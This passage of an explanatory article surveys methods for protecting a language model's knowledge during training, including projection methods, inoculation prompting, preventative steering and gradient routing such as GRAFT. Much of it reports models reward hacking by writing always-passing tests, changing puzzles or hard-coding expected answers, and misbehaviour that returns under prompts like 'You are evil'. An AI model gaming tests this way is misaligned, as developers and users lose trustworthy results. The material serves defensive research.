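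General knowledge scores stayed close to their original level with either sample, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the collapse in mathematics. The difference between the samples was much smaller in OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1, which remained fairly stable under AlphaEdit with both. But with MEMIT, the Wikipedia sample led to severe losses in all three models when edits were made one after another.

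Kwon and colleagues generate a sample by starting the model from a random token and letting it continue. This produces a wider range of text, including code and mathematics, than starting from the usual marker, which mostly produces standard assistant replies that begin with words such as "Certainly!". Generating the sample takes about two hours per model.

OLMo-2's pretraining data are public, so Kwon and colleagues could use those too. After 2,000 edits with MEMIT, the GSM8K score was 0.352 with Wikipedia and 0.485 with a sample of the pretraining data. Text generated by the model itself often did even better, probably because it also reflects what the model learned after pretraining.

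Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that self-generation may miss rare abilities, especially if reinforcement learning has made the model's outputs very uniform. The method protects what the model tends to write, but a model can know many things that it almost never writes unprompted.

### Does high dimension leave enough room?

The yes-or-no model has only two weights, so protecting two questions leaves no way to change them, whereas a language model has billions. If a layer has 2,048 input dimensions and a developer protects 100 randomly chosen directions, projection removes on average about 5 per cent of the squared length of a random update. In practice, related prompts use similar directions, so projection can remove much more.

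Fang, Tzou and colleagues measured how many dimensions were available for updates in Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They recorded the inputs to the model's weight matrices as it worked through problems, and protected the directions that accounted for 99 per cent of the inputs' energy (the sum of their squared values). Averaged across six layers, 34 per cent of the dimensions remained free for the attention matrices, and 29 and 45 per cent for two kinds of feed-forward matrix. One late layer had 251 of 2,048 dimensions free.

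They then trained an adapter that could use only the free directions, to teach tool use and common-sense reasoning to models such as this one. It learned the new tasks about as well as an ordinary adapter, and mathematical reasoning stayed near its earlier level. The protection extended to tests outside the protected sample, but these also covered mathematics, science and related subjects. This is good evidence that a model can learn new tasks this way while keeping one domain of knowledge, but the experiment didn't try to protect everything the model knew.

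An energy threshold can also fail to protect rare knowledge. Suppose one direction carries half of an input's energy, but only on one token in 100,000. It then contributes 0.0005 per cent of the total energy. If 600 free directions share the last 1 per cent, they average about 0.0017 per cent each, so the method would probably treat this direction as free too.

Niu and colleagues built the projection into GRPO and called the resulting method NSPO. They used 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code to define the protected directions, then trained models to be safer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent. Accuracy on the MATH test was 74.8 per cent before training and 75.1 per cent afterwards. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the largest loss was on AlpacaEval, where the win rate fell from 96.2 to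 93.2 per cent.

NSPO also added little training time. On the Llama model, a training step took 85 seconds, compared with 81 for GRPO without a KL penalty and 108 for GRPO with one. However, the mathematics examples in the protected sample came from GSM8K, which was also one of the tests, so part of the evaluation measured knowledge that the method was set up to protect.

When Niu and colleagues increased the protected sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe, probably because protecting more examples leaves fewer directions free for the update. This conflict is less severe with thousands of dimensions than in the two-weight model, but it still exists.

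*CrispEdit* (2026) relaxes the requirement so that more of an edit can be kept. It measures how sharply the loss on a set of general tasks rises in different directions, and removes only the parts of the edit that point in the steep ones. In the yes-or-no model, this steepness depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.159 for an answer with probability 0.802 but only 0.0099 for one with probability 0.99. Answers that the model is sure of therefore restrict the edit less, although a large enough change can still overturn them.

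### Changing what the update has to teach

In inoculation prompting, the developer instructs the model during training to show the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. The method does not restrict the update, but if the instruction already makes the model likely to behave that way, the model has less to learn from the training examples. In Jose and Stastny's runs, inoculation prompting kept cheating from leading to broader misbehaviour.

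The 1 − p effect gives a rough estimate of how much an instruction can shrink the update. Suppose a model would write a certain harmful answer with probability 0.1, and an instruction to act maliciously raises this to 0.8. The push on that answer's logit is then proportional to 0.2 instead of 0.9, less than a quarter as strong. The model may also learn to connect the behaviour with the instruction, so that the behaviour appears less often when the instruction is absent.

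The instruction has to bring out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts for bad advice often failed to produce it, possibly because the untrained model refused. Telling the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. According to the same paper, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate better.

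Preventative steering uses activations instead of words. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice, then add that direction to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), for example, adds a fixed "evil" vector after the 20th of 28 blocks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while training a small adapter on 4,681 malicious answers.

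Suppose the logit for malicious behaviour starts at −2, a probability of 0.12, and the training data would raise it to +2, or 0.88. If steering adds 3 during training, the weights have to raise the logit by only 1. Once the developer removes the vector, the logit is −1 and the probability is 0.27. If steering adds 5, the logit overshoots +2, so training changes the weights to lower it by 1. Without the vector, the logit is then −3 and the probability is 0.05. A vector that is too strong could therefore prevent the model from learning the trait but also teach it something new.

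Neither method guarantees that any particular fact survives, so a developer still has to test other behaviour. For preventative steering, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) proposes measuring general knowledge and compliance with harmful requests at each steering strength, and comparing the results with those from the same training without steering.

Inoculation can also hide a behaviour the model has learned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested models that had been trained on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious and evil. They rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. Instructions about writing code also brought it back to some extent, even one that told the model to write secure code.

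*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied which prompts bring a behaviour back, using two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. The behaviour returned more strongly when a prompt produced activations similar to those in the inoculated training, and this similarity predicted its return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that developers who test only prompts resembling the original instruction could miss others that bring the behaviour back.

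## Sending the update to separate weights

A developer can also decide before training which weights a given kind of sample may change. If a model learns to cheat at programming tests, and training confines what it learned to weights that nothing else depends on, the developer can then switch those weights off. Ideally, this removes only the cheating.

### Masking the gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Gradient Routing*. It has three steps:

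- The developer sets some weights aside, often by adding new neurons to the network.
- The model processes every sample with all its weights in use. If a sample carries the chosen label, the training program sets its gradient to zero everywhere except in the set-aside weights, so only those weights learn from it.
- After training, the developer switches the set-aside weights off.

For a policy-gradient step, the rule becomes

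Δθ = η · A · m(z) ⊙ ∇log π(z)

where the mask m(z) has a 1 for each weight that sample z may change and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For an unlabelled sample the mask contains only ones, which gives the ordinary step.

For example, let the log-odds that a model cheats be −2 + r + f, where r comes from the ordinary weights and f from the set-aside weights. Both start at zero, so the model cheats 12 per cent of the time at first. Suppose rewards for cheating then raise the log-odds to +2. Without a mask, r and f might each rise to 2. Switching off f would then leave log-odds of 0, and the model would cheat half the time. If the program masks every cheating sample, f rises to 4 and r stays at 0, so switching off f returns the rate to 12 per cent.

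### Absorption

Labels are rarely complete. If they were, the developer could filter the labelled samples out of training. Routing has an advantage over filtering only if unlabelled samples of the same kind also tend to update the set-aside weights. Cloud and colleagues call this tendency absorption.

They suggest that the labelled samples create features in the set-aside weights that also help with similar unlabelled samples. The model then predicts those samples better, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. In the example, once f reaches 4, the model gives cheating a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.12. An unlabelled cheating sample then changes r about one-seventh as much as it would have at the start, because of the 1 − p effect.

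This reduction is more reliable in supervised training, where the data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model in the example would also produce about seven times as many cheating rollouts, which would cancel the reduction.

Absorption may also change how each update divides between the two sets of weights. The gradient on a neuron's output weight is proportional to the neuron's activation. If a set-aside neuron has an activation of 0.9 on cheating rollouts and an ordinary neuron has 0.1, the set-aside neuron's output weight gets a gradient nine times as large.

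Cloud and colleagues found signs of absorption in a 303-million-parameter language model. They used a mask to send the updates for the word "California" to a single position in the hidden state. After training, the words most closely associated with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the mask had never applied to them.

### Removing Spanish and biology

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The earlier method of Cloud and colleagues masked the signal that flows backwards through the activations, which disturbs the gradients of other weights and still lets some ordinary weights learn from labelled samples. Selective gradient masking masks the weights' own gradients instead. It also trains the model on some of the ordinary data with the set-aside weights switched off, so that the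 model learns to work without them.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons. They also left varying shares of the Spanish text unlabelled.

To measure how much Spanish the ordinary weights had learned, the researchers trained comparison models without routing on different amounts of Spanish. With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. With its separate weights removed, it predicted Spanish about as well as a comparison model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the second number to the first, which the researchers call leakage, is 0.0067. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model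 learns normally from any Spanish that the filter misses.

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. But Spanish is easy to tell from English, and the researchers chose the unlabelled text at random, whereas a real labelling program would tend to miss particular kinds of sample. Routing made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what a model trained on filtered data reached after 80 per cent of its training.

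The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry could still contain some biology. At any given level of general performance, the routed model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, even when their training also left out the neighbouring subjects. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent.

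Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology and counted how many biology tokens each needed to match a model trained normally on everything:

| How the model lost its biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU, after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
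| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the unwanted subject. The fast relearning suggests that RMU had mostly suppressed the model's knowledge of biology. The routed model relearned as slowly as models that had seen little biology, as expected if it lacked the knowledge. Its slightly weaker general ability may explain some of that slowness. The later part of its relearning curve matched that of a filtered model whose training the researchers had stopped early, at the same level of general performance.

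The researchers also looked for evidence of absorption in the gradients. They took a Spanish–English model trained with complete labels, switched off the masking, and measured the size of each new sample's gradient relative to the size of the weights. Spanish produced much larger gradients than English in the set-aside weights, while English produced only slightly larger ones in the ordinary weights. The large difference in the set-aside weights supports absorption, but the small difference in the ordinary weights doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

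### How forced separation can do damage

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found two problems with strict routing. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. Within the layers' neuron blocks, the repeated stories could update only a set of memorisation neurons, and the other stories could update only the remaining neurons. They wanted to remove the memorised stories afterwards without harming the model's general language ability.

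Even before any removal, the model predicted new stories clearly worse than an ordinary model did. The repeated stories also contain useful information about English, which the mask kept the general neurons from learning.

Removing the memorisation neurons then made the model worse still, and the damage grew with the length of training. No sample had updated both sets of neurons, but both were active on every sample. Suppose a common word should have log-odds of 3 and the memorisation neurons happen to supply 1. The general neurons then learn to supply only 2. Removing the memorisation neurons lowers the word's probability from 0.95 to 0.88, even though the word is unrelated to the memorised stories. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and prove for a simple linear network that removing the memorisation neurons doesn't give the same model as training without the memorised sample.

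Cloud and colleagues' results call for similar caution. They routed 20 words related to virology into chosen neurons of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Switching those neurons off raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous-biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. The effect became specific to biology only after a brief repair. After 32 training steps on general text and some retraining on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on general text.

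The damage in the Spanish and biology experiments was milder. One likely reason is that Shilov and colleagues trained the model partly with the set-aside weights off, which discourages co-adaptation. Spanish is probably also easier to separate from English than some children's stories are from others.

Ghosal and colleagues' own solution lets most neurons learn from every text. Each text also activates its own small selection from a pool of extra neurons, called memorisation sinks. Each sink is usually inactive, so the rest of the network can't come to rely on it. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones, without making the model worse at new text. A follow-up, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), gives each source a fixed selection of sinks. Switching off one article's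 sinks removed most of the facts that appeared only in that article, while facts shared by several articles remained.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also relax the separation. They give each of four specialist subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own module. In their 800-million-parameter model, a batch of specialist text always updates its module and half the time also updates the general weights. Updating the general weights more often makes the model better at the subject but separates the subject less cleanly.

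When half of the training data was unlabelled, this method removed knowledge of the specialist subjects better than filtering did. After removal, the routed model was about as good at those subjects as a normally trained model is after 60 per cent of its training, while the filtered model matched one after 85 per cent. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

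### GRAFT

All of these experiments except Cloud and colleagues' smallest ones trained models to predict text. Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, with an agent that had to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts on a five-by-five grid. They trained one module for each kind of goal. When the training program could distinguish diamonds from ghosts only 5 per cent of the time, the diamond module alone did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

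Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to language models trained with GRPO. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two adapters of equal size to every layer. One adapter stays in the finished model, and the other is removable. Training works as follows:

- The model attempts the main task with both adapters on. A checking program flags some of the rollouts that cheat. Flagged rollouts update only the removable adapter, and all other rollouts update both.
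- The model also practises an anchor task, which offers no way to cheat. Here only the permanent adapter is on, and only that adapter learns.
- At the end, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

The flag doesn't change a rollout's reward. A flagged rollout updates one adapter instead of two, so GRAFT doubles its gradient to keep the total update about the same size. Without the doubling, flagged behaviour would be reinforced less than other behaviour, and the flag would act as a mild penalty. AdamW's scaling would largely cancel both the masking and the doubling, so GRAFT bases that scaling on the gradients before masking and doubling.

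GRAFT also changes the baseline to the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, two wrong ones and a flagged rollout that cheated successfully, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The usual baseline is the mean of all four rewards, 0.5, so the unflagged rollouts would score +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 before the division by σ. These add up to −0.5, so the permanent adapter would receive more penalty than reward. With GRAFT's baseline of 0.33, the scores are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to zero.

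### Results with Qwen3-8B

The main experiment used Countdown puzzles written as code. The model wrote a solution and a test for it, and received the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing the rule against reusing numbers, or changing the puzzle. The checking program flagged only the first kind of cheating. The anchor task used ordinary programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website.

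The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model cheated. The last two columns give results on versions of two programming tests that the researchers had altered to make cheating possible. The model had not trained on these versions.

| Model | Countdown | LeetCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | up to 38 | 39.6 | 8.7 |
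| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 1.6 | 9.9 | 1.2 |

On a version of Countdown where cheating was impossible, the finished model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. A comparison run updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one. That model solved as many puzzles but still cheated about 22 per cent of the time, so routing explains the drop in cheating but not the improvement at the puzzles.

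Penalising the flagged rollouts worked less well than GRAFT, because the model kept cheating in other ways. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering also left more cheating, although inoculation prompting matched GRAFT when only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

The LeetCode column shows that learning to cheat at Countdown also affected the model's behaviour on another task. With both adapters on, the model often wrote the expected test answers directly into its code, a form of cheating that the Countdown puzzles don't allow. Deleting one adapter removed this side effect as well, but the rates with both adapters on varied widely between runs.

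The separation was also incomplete. Ward and colleagues tried five other versions of the prompts that were less like the training task. In four of them, training had hardly changed the rate of cheating, yet deleting the removable adapter lowered the model's score by 3 to 7 points. Unflagged rollouts train both adapters, so some useful skill probably ended up in the removable one.

### Whether absorption explains the results

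Ward and colleagues describe three ways in which GRAFT could keep unflagged cheating out of the permanent adapter. First, the model may produce little unflagged cheating, because flagged cheating already earns the full reward. Second, the removable adapter may already make unflagged cheating likely, so each such rollout causes a smaller update. Third, a larger share of each update may go to the removable adapter. They call only the third absorption, but Cloud and colleagues also use the term for the smaller updates.

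In the Countdown experiment, the two unflagged kinds of cheating never became common during training. The permanent adapter had few such rollouts to learn from, so their low final rate is not evidence of absorption. In exploratory tests on small tasks, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation in gradient size that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

A supervised experiment with Qwen3-32B rules out the first explanation, because its training data were fixed. The model learned from records of other models' programming work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. After training, with the removable adapter deleted, the model cheated on none of the 99 test tasks, even though the prompt told it to cheat. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30 per cent of the tasks, and a model trained without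 routing cheated on about 80 per cent.

The rate of zero is hard to interpret, because if deleting the adapter had only removed what training added, the model should have cheated about as often as the untrained one. One possibility is co-adaptation: the permanent adapter may have learned to reduce cheating while the removable one strongly increased it. With ordinary prompts, most methods held the cheating rate below about 5 per cent, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

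In six small tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method tested, but it can also fail. When the researchers left out the anchor training, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two of the six and below the starting model's in another. In a harder version of one task, the model ended up cheating on every attempt, so training had no honest behavior to reinforce in the permanent adapter.

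### What the separate weights can reveal

Routing needs labels for at least part of the unwanted behaviour. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to avoid labels by starting one adapter with a bias towards cheating, so that it would attract the relevant gradients. This suppressed about 63 per cent of the cheating, less than methods that use labelled examples do.

The developer also has to set the weights aside before training begins. Routing then shows where new learning went, but it can't locate what the model already knew. Boglioni and colleagues could place invented people's details in chosen weights because the model had never seen those details before. A developer can't use routing to find which weights in a finished model hold the capital of Peru.

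GRAFT freezes the original weights, so training can't erase any knowledge stored in them, and deleting both adapters restores the starting model exactly. The permanent adapter can still suppress a fact or change an unrelated answer while it is on. Ward and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on puzzles and programming, so their results don't show what happened to its knowledge of other subjects.

Testing attribution by routing could take less compute than retraining. OpenAI, for instance, knew which rollouts had received the Nerdy reward. If those rollouts had updated only a separate adapter, OpenAI could have switched the adapter off and counted mentions of goblins under other prompts. A large drop would have been good evidence that the habit had spread through those updates.

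A model with the adapter switched off would still differ from one trained without the reward, because its other weights would have adjusted to the adapter and learned from rollouts that the whole model produced. Switching the adapter off is therefore neither replay nor recollection, and it can't undo the effect of goblins that had already entered the supervised data.

The evidence so far comes from small models or artificial tasks. Apart from the single supervised experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest models tested had 5 billion parameters for pretraining and 8 billion for reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and report that Anthropic, where two of them work, has not used it on its production models. They also don't know whether later instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback would preserve the separation.
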